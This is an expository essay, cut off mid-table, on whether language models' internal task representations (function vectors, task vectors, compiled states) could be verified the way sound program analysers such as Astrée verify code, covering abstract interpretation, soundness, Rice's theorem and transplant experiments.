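# Can the internal task representations of language models be verified as program analysers verify code?

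## What is being asked, and what counts as a guarantee?

Program verification is the study of how to prove mathematically what software will and will not do. For some programs, verification tools can prove that a certain kind of error will not occur in any run, including runs nobody has tried. A language model is also software, but no programmer specified how it should count months or translate French. Training sets its billions of numerical weights, and researchers then study the trained model to find out how it works. They have found that a model often holds the task it is doing in a compact internal state, separate from the particular question, and that copying this state into another run can make the model do the same task there. The question is whether anyone could give the same kind of guarantee about such a state that program analysers give about code.

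Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces both neural networks and program verification to Alan Turing, who in 1948 proposed machines that learn and in 1949 wrote a proof that a short program computes the factorial correctly. Albarghouthi treats a neural network as a program, a graph of arithmetic operations in which the size of the input fixes the length of any loop in advance. In that respect it is simpler than most programs. The difficulty is that its weights have no variable names, comments or stated purpose.

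### Inside a language model

A language model takes a prompt, which is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes information flowing in two directions, through the layers at each token position and across positions. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Information moves across positions through attention heads, and each layer has several. A head computes a key and a value at every position, and a query at the current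 one. It compares the query with the keys at the current and earlier positions, then adds their values to the current residual stream, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query. The rest of the layer is a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so keys and values do not change once the model has computed them. The software stores them in a key-value cache and, as *TokenGate* (2026) describes, adds to it with each new token.

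A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same. Even in Llama 3 70B, which Beckmann and Butlin put at no more than a twentieth of the size of frontier systems, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 key-value heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions). Each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of about eight million.

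Researchers can read some of a model's internal representations. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review evidence that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving the residual stream along one of these directions strengthens the corresponding concept. This is why adding a vector during a run can have an intelligible effect.

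A prompt can also contain worked examples. If it pairs several English words with their opposites and ends on an unpaired word, a capable model will usually give that word's opposite, even though the prompt doesn't name the task and the model's weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### Month plus three

Suppose a prompt pairs March with June and April with July, then ends on a month with no partner. The task is to move three months ahead. A researcher runs the model on many such prompts, then transplants an internal state from those runs into a run on a new prompt that contains February and no examples. The model outputs "May". This example comes from *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check*.

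A task representation is a state inside the model that encodes which operation to perform, apart from the particular input. The best-known kind is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build from the average outputs of a few attention heads. They stress that a function vector triggers a procedure the model already contains, rather than performing the task itself. The same list of numbers means nothing in a different model. "This vector adds three months" is therefore shorthand for a claim about the vector together with one particular model, the prompt, the layer and position where the vector is inserted, and the strength of the insertion.

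A correct answer of "May" does not show that the model will always give the right month, because a state that made the model output "May" for every prompt would produce the same answer. More correct answers help, but the claim is not definite until someone specifies which prompts "always" covers. If it covers twelve prompts, one per month in a single fixed layout, and the software always takes the most probable token, then twelve runs settle it. If it covers every ten-token prompt that mentions a month, nobody can run them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 sequences of that length, and even the small share that mention a month is far too many.

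A specification states precisely which inputs a claim covers and what must be true of the output. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual form for networks: if the input x belongs to a set X, then the output f(x) belongs to a set Y. For example, X might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a certain amount per pixel, and Y might be all outputs in which "cat" scores highest.

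No one can write a full specification for most of what people want neural networks to do. Albarghouthi calls it unrealistic to prove that a network translates English into Hindi correctly, because correct translation has no mathematical definition. Verifiers instead check partial properties, such as that a small change to the input doesn't change the answer, or that a controller never commands a forbidden speed. Month plus three is easier to specify. A table with twelve rows defines the right answers completely, so the only difficulty is defining which prompts count as inputs.

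### Sound and complete

A method for checking a specification is sound if every property it declares proved is true for every case the specification covers. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time.

| | Method reports "proved" | Method does not report "proved" |
|---|---|---|
| **Property is true** | Correct proof | Missed proof: a false alarm or an "unknown". A complete method avoids this box. |
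| **Property is false** | Missed error. A sound method avoids this box. | Correct refusal |

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A tool that never reports "proved" is sound, and one that always reports "proved" is complete. *Of compiler warnings discussions* (2013), a blog post from the makers of Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, describes two more realistic analysers, which look for reads and writes past the end of an array. The first warns of every such access, along with a few harmless ones, so it is sound but incomplete. The second warns only of real errors but misses a few, so it is complete but unsound. The post treats both as useful, but only the first lets an engineer conclude from the absence of a warning that an access is within bounds.

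The harmless warnings are false alarms, and they usually come from over-approximation. A sound method often cannot compute exactly what a system might do, so it computes a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. If the whole set is acceptable, so is the system, but an unacceptable part may contain only impossible behaviours. Liu and colleagues describe this happening in network verifiers, where a solver reports a violation because its estimate of the possible outputs extends outside the permitted set, although the true outputs all lie within it. They count a solver as incomplete if it does this or if it ever returns "unknown".

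The meanings of "sound" and "complete" vary between literatures. Smaragdakis (2016) points out that people who analyse programs by running them typically call an analysis "sound" if it warns only of true bugs, which is close to the reverse of the meaning here. "Complete" has a second sense in abstract interpretation, the theory of analysing programs through simplified descriptions of their states, where it applies to the simplification, or abstraction. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) explains that an abstraction is complete when computing with the simplified descriptions is as precise as computing exactly and simplifying at the end.

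### Why testing is not enough

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the classic argument that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know beforehand which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right.

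This slogan is slightly too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that running every input is a proof when the set of inputs is finite and small enough. The twelve month prompts are such a set. When the prompts can't all be run, a single wrong answer still refutes a claim about all of them, but a right answer shows only that the model is correct on that prompt, unless there is some further reason to think that the untried prompts behave in the same way.

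In the scheme above, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) classifies testing as complete but not sound. A procedure that searches for failures and reports "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because it gives the right verdict whenever no failure exists. It is not sound, because it can miss failures that do exist. Patrick Cousot, one of the two founders of abstract interpretation, draws the same contrast in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*. He writes that testing considers a subset of the possible runs and can miss errors, while a sound analysis considers a superset and can report errors that don't exist.

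Statistics can give some reason to trust untried cases. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from some source all give the right month, a standard calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on prompts from that source is below about one in a thousand. This is enough for many purposes, but it does not guarantee a right answer on any particular untried prompt, and the bound does not apply to prompts from a different source.

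Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without trouble. That record no longer supports inferring a low failure rate if human drivers, once used to such cars, start to drive more aggressively around them. Adversaries are a worse problem than changing conditions because they look for untested cases. The paper notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

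Their definition of a guarantee is broader than soundness over every case. It includes a proof that a system meets its specification for all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and even an estimate of such a bound, provided that the estimate converges as computation increases. All of these are stronger than a good test score. For the month vector, though, only the proof would justify the word "always", because even a bound of one in a billion would not rule out failure.

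Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. If sampling inputs cannot establish correctness, an argument from the internal structure might, because one step of reasoning about a structure can cover infinitely many inputs. In one sense neural networks suit this approach very well, since anyone who holds the weights can inspect every operation. But Dijkstra was addressing programmers, and he made it part of their job to produce something "usefully structured" so that a proof would be feasible. Nobody does this for a trained network, so a proof has to work with whatever structure training produced.

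A proof also covers only the object it describes, which may differ from the one in use. Szász and colleagues observe that verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas computers run it in rounded arithmetic, where the order and precision of the operations affect the result. For example, adding 1 to 2^24 and then subtracting 2^24 gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. They prove that a verifier that is sound for the real-number version of a network can be unsound for the deployed version.

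### What each field is after

Sound program analysis aims to find every error of a chosen kind that could occur in any run of a program. Network verification aims to prove that a particular network, with fixed weights, meets a specification on a given set of inputs. Steering aims to change a model's behaviour in a useful way by adding a vector to its activations during a run.

The month vector comes from the third of these fields, since a function vector inserted into a run is one kind of steering vector. Practitioners choose a layer, a position and a strength, as *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) sets out, and then test how well the result works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the advantages of steering as a modest need for data, no change to the weights and little overhead at run time. Researchers in the field don't assume that steering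 works uniformly, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that its effectiveness varies with the concept, the prompt template and the layer. Someone steering a model towards politer answers can tolerate a few prompts on which the vector has no effect, but one such prompt within the specification is a counterexample to the claim that the model will always answer with the right month.

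## How does a program analyser prove something about every run, and what does it give up?

When a program has too many inputs to try one by one, an analyser can compute with descriptions that each stand for many values, such as "x is between 0 and 10". Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977, is the general theory of how to do this without missing any behaviour.

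### Replacing states with descriptions

A program's state consists of its current position in the code and the value of every variable. For a given line, let S be the set of all states that can occur there in any run. Executing a statement f on every state in S produces a new set, f(S). A tool that could compute these sets exactly could answer any question about which states arise, but the sets are often infinite or too large to store.

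The analyser therefore replaces each set of states with a description from a chosen family, called the abstract domain. One simple and useful domain, the interval domain, stores only a lower and an upper bound for each variable, however many states there are.

Two functions connect sets with descriptions. The abstraction function α turns a set into its most precise description. If x can be 0, 3 or 10, α gives the interval [0, 10]. The concretisation function γ turns a description into the set of everything it covers, here the whole numbers from 0 to 10. Applying α and then γ keeps the three real values but adds eight that x never takes.

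The functions α and γ form a Galois connection if, for every set S and every description a:

α(S) ⊑ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a)

Here S ⊆ γ(a) means that a covers every state in S. The symbol ⊑ compares descriptions, and for intervals α(S) ⊑ a means that α(S) lies inside a. The condition guarantees that α(S) is the tightest description that covers S. Some domains have no tightest description. For example, no polygon fits most tightly around a disc, because cutting off a corner always gives a closer fit. Designers of such domains define soundness using γ alone.

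### Computing with descriptions

For each kind of statement f, the analyser's designers write an abstract version f# that works on descriptions. To add two intervals, it adds their lower bounds and their upper bounds. To subtract [c, d] from [a, b], it returns [a − d, b − c], because the smallest possible result comes from taking the largest value away from the smallest. The abstract version is sound if, for every set S:

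α(f(S)) ⊑ f#(α(S))

The left side is the ideal answer, found by executing f on all the real states and then describing the results. The analyser computes the right side by describing the states first and then applying f# to the description. Soundness requires the analyser's answer to include the ideal one. If the two sides are equal for every S, f# is complete in the sense used in abstract interpretation.

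A sequence of sound steps is also sound, so designers can prove soundness once for each kind of statement instead of once for each program. Software can do this proof. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had language models write abstract operations for neural network verifiers. A solver then either proved an operation sound for every description or returned a counterexample, which went into the next prompt. This produced a sound operation for HardSigmoid, a function for which the literature had none in the abstract domain they used.

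When a program branches, the analyser follows both branches and merges the results. Suppose a program sets y to 1 if x is below 5 and to 3 otherwise. The merged description of y is the interval [1, 3], which includes 2, although no run produces that value.

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) calls loops "by far the most delicate construct to analyze". Suppose a counter i starts at 0 and the program adds 1 to it while it is below a million. An analyser that followed the loop one pass at a time would compute the range of i as [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and would need a million passes. If the loop had no limit, the analyser would never finish.

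Widening solves this by overshooting. When the upper bound keeps growing, the analyser raises it to infinity, giving [0, ∞). It then checks whether another pass through the loop could lead outside this interval. The loop's test lets only values below a million into the body, so adding 1 gives at most a million, which is still inside. The value starts inside the interval and no pass can take it outside, so by mathematical induction it stays inside after any number of passes, which makes the interval an invariant. Induction is how the analyser can cover an unlimited number of steps with a finite computation. The analyser then makes a few more passes, called narrowing, to tighten the interval to [0, 1,000,000].

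Once it has a stable description for every line, the analyser checks each operation that could go wrong. If the interval for a divisor excludes zero, no run divides by zero at that point. If the interval includes zero, the analyser raises an alarm.

### Paying for precision

Suppose a program reads a whole number x between 0 and 10, then sets y = x − x. y is 0 in every run. The interval analyser takes the range of x for both operands and computes [0, 10] − [0, 10] = [−10, 10]. If the specification requires y to be less than 1, the analyser raises an alarm, although no run violates the specification.

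This answer is sound, because [−10, 10] contains the true result, 0, but it is much looser than it could be. Intervals cannot express that the two operands are the same number, so the analyser treats them as unrelated, and two unrelated numbers between 0 and 10 can differ by anything from −10 to 10.

Relational domains can express such facts. The octagon domain records bounds on each variable and on the sum and difference of every pair. If a program sets z = x and then y = x − z, an octagon analyser records after the first statement that x − z is 0. It then finds that y is 0 and raises no alarm. The polyhedron domain is more expressive because it allows linear inequalities over any number of variables.

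This precision requires more memory and time. With n variables, the analyser stores 2n numbers at each line for intervals, but up to about 2n² for octagons. The table shows the difference for a program with 10,000 variables.

| Domain | What it records | Result for y after z = x; y = x − z | Numbers stored per line for 10,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Bounds on each variable | [−10, 10] | 20,000 |
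| Octagons | Also bounds on sums and differences of pairs | 0 | Up to about 200 million |
| Polyhedra | Any linear inequalities | 0 | No fixed limit |

Practical analysers are selective about using domains that need a lot of computation. Astrée, which the Cousots and their colleagues began building in Paris in 2001, looks for errors in C programs. Their paper *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* explains that it applies octagons only to small groups of variables, usually three or four, and chooses the groups automatically. Astrée also simplifies expressions before analysing them. For example, it turns z = x; y = x − z, a pattern that occurs in machine-generated programs, into z = x; y = 0.

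An analyser can complete a proof without finding the exact answer. Cousot and colleagues give the example of a rate limiter, a short program whose output follows an input between −128 and 128 but can change by at most 16 per step. The output also stays between −128 and 128, but intervals alone cannot prove this. With octagons, Astrée proves that the output stays between −261 and 261. That is about twice the true range, but it is enough to rule out an overflow.

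### Why no analyser can be perfect

A better domain removes some false alarms, but no domain removes all of them from every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which covers properties that depend on what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide which is the case for every program.

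For example, no tool can always stop and correctly answer whether a program can divide by zero. If we add a line that divides by zero to the end of a program P that contains no divisions, the new program divides by zero exactly when P finishes. Such a tool could therefore determine whether any division-free program finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

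An analyser for general programs therefore cannot be sound, always terminate and avoid false alarms all at once. École Normale Supérieure's *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to the subject, describes unsound tools that may run forever as easy to design, and sound tools that always terminate as much harder. Astrée is sound and always terminates, but it can raise false alarms.

*Elusive but Coverable*, by Nicklas Carpenter and Roberto Giacobazzi, uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every number, whether the number lies in the tightest interval around the program's possible values. The same is true of every other abstraction except the useless one that rules nothing out. A sound analyser that always terminates must therefore give looser intervals for some programs. The tool Daikon instead runs programs, records the values it observes, and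 reports likely invariants, which later runs may break.

Rice's theorem allows precise analysis of particular programs. Blanchet and colleagues note that for any finite class of programs, some abstract domain gives full precision. The theorem also depends on programs being able to run indefinitely. A fixed neural network with a bounded input always finishes, so the obstacle to analysing it exactly is the amount of computation required.

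### Where the precision goes

Completeness for every possible set of states is rare, so researchers also study local completeness, which requires an analysis to be exact only for one particular set. Write ρ(S) for γ(α(S)), which is the set S plus all the extra states that its description lets in. A statement or program f is locally complete for S if:

ρ(f(ρ(S))) = ρ(f(S))

In other words, the extra states make no difference to the final description.

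*Elusive but Coverable* gives an example in which a program outputs 100 if its input is 7 and otherwise runs forever without output. If the only inputs are 0 and 10, the program never outputs anything. But the smallest interval containing both inputs is [0, 10], which includes 7, so an interval analysis reports that the program might output 100. The analysis is therefore not locally complete for these inputs. If 7 is also an input, the interval is still [0, 10], but the program can output 100, so the same analysis is exact.

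When every step of a program is locally complete for the states that reach it, no imprecision builds up, so the analysis raises no false alarm about any property the domain can express. It would be useful to know in advance which programs are locally complete for a given domain and set of inputs.

Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove that no algorithm can list every locally complete program without also listing some that are not locally complete. Given any algorithm that lists only locally complete programs, one can mechanically construct a locally complete program that it omits. They prove the same about the programs that are not locally complete. These results hold for every domain that conveys some information, provided that the set of inputs is not empty and the domain's description of it includes at least one value outside the set. No tool can therefore determine for every program whether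 an analysis of it could be exact.

However, a program can list representatives of the locally complete class. Carpenter and Giacobazzi describe a transformation that makes any program locally complete by removing the outputs that cause the imprecision. When the transformed program receives an input covered by the description, it computes the original program's output. It then runs the original program on more and more of the real inputs, and returns the output only once the description of the results so far includes it. If this never happens, the transformed program runs forever, which is why it never outputs 100 in the example above.

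If the original program was already locally complete, this transformation doesn't change the function it computes. Applying it to every program therefore produces a list that includes, for each locally complete program, at least one that computes the same function. The proof requires a technical continuity condition and an abstract domain in which a computer can check whether a value fits a description. Carpenter and Giacobazzi hope the construction will lead to methods for repairing code so that analysers handle it more precisely. The transformation can't yet serve that purpose because it can change what a program does, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether it has.

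Whether a program belongs to the locally complete class depends only on the function it computes. An analyser works through the code statement by statement, so its precision also depends on how the code is written, as Roberto Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues proved in 2020. The statements y = 0 and y = x − x always have the same effect, but an interval analyser gives 0 for the first and [−10, 10] for the second.

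Real programs have the same problem. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives the example of a program that stores the answer to "is X zero?" in a variable B, and later divides by X only if B is false. The division is safe, but an analyser that describes B and X separately loses the connection between them and raises a false alarm. It would not do so if the program tested X directly before dividing. Astrée has a special domain for tracking such connections.

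This makes analysers hard to predict. David Monniaux, one of Astrée's designers, has argued that a seemingly irrelevant change to a program can alter an analysis's result. He also points out that widening can miss an invariant that the chosen domain can express.

### Astrée at Airbus

Astrée's main success has been with flight-control software. It looks for run-time errors, such as divisions by zero, overflows and reads past the end of an array. Users mostly don't have to write a specification for these errors, because the C standard already defines which operations are invalid.

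In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. Cousot and colleagues later reported results for programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines. The largest took almost twelve hours to analyse, and none of the three produced a false alarm. The team extended Astrée to the A380's flight-control software, which Cousot (2007) put at a million lines.

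Eliminating false alarms took a lot of work. Blanchet and colleagues started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume every alarm was false. They traced the alarms to their causes and improved the analyser until the alarms disappeared. They estimated that checking the alarms by hand for a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

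Some of the improvements required new mathematics. Flight-control programs contain digital filters, which repeatedly combine new sensor readings with earlier results. On a graph, each step of a filter rotates the set of possible values and shrinks it slightly. If the analyser describes this set with a box or an octagon, a corner always sticks out after the rotation, so the description never becomes stable. The team therefore added a domain of ellipses, which have no corners and do become stable. Cousot and colleagues point out that supplying the correct bounds would not have helped, because intervals cannot show that a filter stays within them.

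*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, describes using the finished tool on a program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each analysis took about six hours. The first raised 467 alarms, and adjusting the settings for loops reduced the number to 327.

Many of the remaining alarms came from one widely used function, which looks up two neighbouring entries in a table and divides by their difference. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, so the divisor is never zero. Astrée had not kept track that the two entries were neighbours, much as an interval analyser does not keep track that both operands in x − x are the same. The engineers set it to analyse each position in the table separately, which left only 11 alarms in the whole program. They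 eventually eliminated all the false alarms.

At least one of the last 11 alarms was real. A line of code added two constants and stored the result in a variable too small to hold it. Most compilers do what the programmer probably intended, but the C standard leaves the result up to the compiler.

Astrée does not accept programs that use recursion or request memory while running, and its users have to supply facts about the outside world, such as the range of each sensor and how long the program will run. The running time matters in one of Cousot and colleagues' examples, where rounding errors build up in a variable for as long as the program runs. Astrée proves that the variable stays below 30.72, but only for the first 3.6 million ticks of the program's clock. As Souyris and Delmas note, a program with no run-time errors can still be unsafe.

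Other kinds of software have been harder to analyse. *INS*, a project description from the French research funding agency ANR, reports on AstréeA, a successor to Astrée designed for programs whose tasks run concurrently. After four years of development, AstréeA could analyse an entire 1.6-million-line Airbus program, but it still raised many alarms.

### Deliberate unsoundness

Most analysers must handle code that is less restricted than flight-control software. Livshits and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that every realistic whole-program analyser they knew of was deliberately unsound in places.

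JavaScript's eval function runs text as code, and that text may not exist until the program is running. A sound analyser would have to assume that eval could do almost anything, including changing every variable the program can reach. The results would be too vague to use, and they could be too large to compute, because imprecision leaves the analyser more possibilities to follow. Many analysers therefore give up soundness here and assume that eval does nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance.

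Livshits and colleagues call an analyser "soundy" if it covers all the behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignores some behaviour of a few that experts know are hard to analyse. They defend this as reasonable engineering, since a tool that finds bugs or completes code can be useful without being sound. But they object that researchers often mention these gaps only in passing, so readers assume the analysis is sound. They note that few large JavaScript programs avoid eval entirely, so an analysis that is "sound except for eval" may not be sound for most of the programs people care about. Smaragdakis similarly notes that an analysis that is sound for a simplified version of a language is usually not sound for the full language.

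Astrée also supports only part of the language it analyses, but it rejects programs that use unsupported features. A soundy analyser accepts such programs and assumes the difficult features do less than they really do. If it raises no alarms, the program may still have errors in the behaviour it ignored.

### Reusing a proof

Large programs consist of procedures, which are named pieces of code that other parts of the program can call. An analyser can save work by analysing a procedure once and keeping a summary of the result. A summary has a precondition, which must be true when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which will be true when it finishes.

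For example, a C procedure could add three months to a month number m by returning (m + 2) % 12 + 1, where % gives the remainder after division. For February (m = 2), the result is 5, or May. If m is between 1 and 12, then m + 2 is between 3 and 14, the remainder is between 0 and 11, and the result is between 1 and 12. An interval analyser can therefore produce the summary "if m is between 1 and 12, the result is between 1 and 12".

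The analyser can reuse this summary wherever the program calls the procedure, as long as it first proves that m is between 1 and 12 there. This is sound whatever the rest of the program does, because the original proof covered every state that satisfies the precondition, including all those that can occur at the new call. If the precondition might fail, the summary guarantees nothing. For example, if m is −5, the procedure returns −2, which is not a month.

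A summary may discard useful information. The one above guarantees that the result is a valid month number, but not that it is the right one. An analyser could prove that the number is right by treating the twelve months as separate cases, as the Airbus engineers had Astrée do with each table position. Astrée analyses a procedure again each time the program calls it, instead of using a summary of this kind. This is more precise but repeats work.

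The precondition also has to cover everything that can affect the result. If the procedure read the number of months to add from a variable that other code could change, a precondition about m alone would not guarantee the right month. A similar summary for a function vector would need a precondition covering everything in the new prompt and in the model's other activations that could change the answer.

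## How are task representations extracted and transplanted?

Researchers look for task representations by transplanting internal states from one run of a model to another, because nothing in a trained model labels where each task is represented. This differs from compiled code, where the compiler gives each procedure a known address, so an analyser can tell which instructions belong to it.

### Task vectors

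Two groups independently published experiments of this kind in October 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, began with a hypothesis about in-context learning. Suppose a prompt reads "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and the model answers "Yellow". They proposed that the earlier layers compress the examples S into a vector θ, and that the later layers apply θ to the query x ("Corn") without looking back at the examples. If T is the model's output, then:

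T(S, x) = g(x, θ), where θ = A(S)

A stands for what the earlier layers do to the examples, and g for what the later layers do with the result.

An ordinary run can't test this, because attention gives every layer access to both the examples and the query. The earlier layers could mix the query into θ, and the later layers could attend to the examples directly. Hendel and colleagues prevented both. They first ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum", and copied the residual stream at the final arrow after layer L. This copy, θ, could not depend on "Corn", which was not in the prompt. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone, so that the later layers had no examples to attend to, and replaced the residual stream at the arrow after layer L with θ.

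The experiments covered 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as naming a country's capital, in seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The layer used for each model was the one that worked best on separate data. Transplanting θ kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same short prompts without θ reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, changed a capital letter to lower case correctly 46 per cent of the time with the task's vector and 100 per cent with examples in the prompt. It gave the correct next letter of the alphabet 100 per cent of the time with the vector and 86 per cent with the examples.

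Hendel and colleagues also left the examples for one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the vector's task in 77 and 78 per cent of cases. A transplanted state can therefore override the examples in the prompt, but it doesn't always.

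### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the model carry the task. They started with a similar experiment, averaging the residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts and adding the average to runs without examples. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24 per cent of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads responsible, since heads move information between positions.

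Their procedure would work as follows for the month task. Write a_h(p) for the output of head h at the last token of prompt p. The researcher takes a set P of prompts that demonstrate the task and that the model answers correctly, and averages each head's output over them:

ā_h = (1/|P|) Σ a_h(p), summing over every p in P

Because the prompts have different queries, averaging removes most of what is specific to each one and keeps what they share, which includes the task but also the layout of the prompts.

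Next, the researcher shuffles the answers in the examples, so that March might go with December and April with June. The shuffled prompts look the same but no longer demonstrate a rule, so the model is less likely to answer the query correctly. The researcher runs the model on a shuffled prompt p̃ whose right answer is y, replaces the output of one head with its average from the good prompts, and measures how much the probability of y rises:

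CIE(h, p̃) = P(y | p̃, with head h set to ā_h) − P(y | p̃)

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If the model gives "May" a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.12 after the researcher replaces the head's output, the head's CIE on that prompt is 0.07.

Averaging these effects over many shuffled prompts and all the tasks gives each head a single score. Todd and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring heads of GPT-J's 448, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. If H is the set of heads they kept, the function vector for a task is:

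v = Σ ā_h, summing over every h in H

The heads in H are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. To use the vector, the researcher adds it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Adding it near the end of the model has much less effect, which suggests that producing the answer requires further computation in the later layers.

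The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

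These figures count only queries the model answered correctly when it had ten good examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector brings out. On 34 other tasks without examples, GPT-J reached 46 per cent and Llama 2 74 per cent.

The vectors also worked in prompts that looked different. When Todd and colleagues tried the vectors in 20 other layouts without examples, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym 68 per cent of the time with the vector, and almost never without it. The French vector came from prompts that translated single words, but with it GPT-J sometimes went on to translate the rest of the sentence.

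Todd and colleagues then tried to build new tasks by adding and subtracting vectors. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. They combined the three vectors to make one for naming the capital of the last country, which here is Paris:

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

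In GPT-J this vector gave the right answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the model was given ten examples of the task and 15 per cent with a function vector extracted from such examples. The same method did worse than examples on other tasks. It was right 6 per cent of the time when the task was to translate the last item into French, compared with 45 per cent with examples. For the past tense, it was right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent with examples. A sequence of sound steps in a program analyser is always sound, but no similar rule guarantees that adding function vectors that work will produce another that works.

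Neither group fully explained how a model forms these vectors or uses them. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still described the mechanism as poorly understood, and conjectured that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

### States that carry a programming task

Most of the answers in these experiments were a single word. Three years later, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested whether models hold whole programming tasks in a form that researchers can copy and edit. Each prompt starts with a description of the task, such as writing a Java function that adds up the digits of a whole number, and ends with the same suffix of formatting instructions.

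The model reads the whole prompt and stores keys and values for every position. The researchers then mask the description, so later tokens cannot attend to it, and let the model write the program. In an ordinary transformer, any information the model still has about the task must be in the keys and values it stored at the suffix while the description was visible.

Christensen and colleagues screened 26 instruction-tuned models in this way on 310 problems (31 tasks in each of 10 programming languages). They invented three of the tasks so that no model could solve the whole set from memory alone. A model solved a problem only if its program passed every unit test, meaning that it returned the right output for each test input. The strongest coding models still solved many problems with the description masked, while the scores of weaker and older models tended to fall more.

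The researchers call what remains at the suffix a compiled state, and write it as Z. It is a much larger object than a function vector, because it consists of the keys and values at many layers and positions. They describe a task by its function f (what the program computes), its language λ, and its strategy s (whether the program uses a loop or a function that calls itself). Their hypothesis is that each of these makes a separate contribution to the state:

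Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

Z₀ is the part that all tasks share. If the hypothesis is right, subtracting the state for adding digits in Rust from the state for multiplying digits in Rust leaves only the change of function. That difference should be about the same in every language, so adding it to the state for a Java sum should make the model multiply in Java.

To estimate this difference, the researchers average the states of several prompts for each combination of function and language, which gives Z̄. They then average over a set Λ of languages. The edit that changes function f into f* is:

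Δ_F[f* ← f] = the average, over every language λ′ in Λ, of Z̄(f*, λ′) − Z̄(f, λ′)

The prompts that supply these states are the donors, and the prompt whose state the researchers edit is the recipient. The edited state is Z + αΔ, where α sets the edit's strength and equals 1 in the main experiments. In a leave-one-context-out estimate, Λ excludes the recipient's language. Otherwise, an edit estimated from Java prompts might carry a plan for the particular Java program, and its success would be weak evidence that the function has its own representation.

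The researchers used these edits in three tests, shown here for a program that multiplies digits in Java.

| Test | What the recipient prompt asks for | What the researchers add |
|---|---|---|
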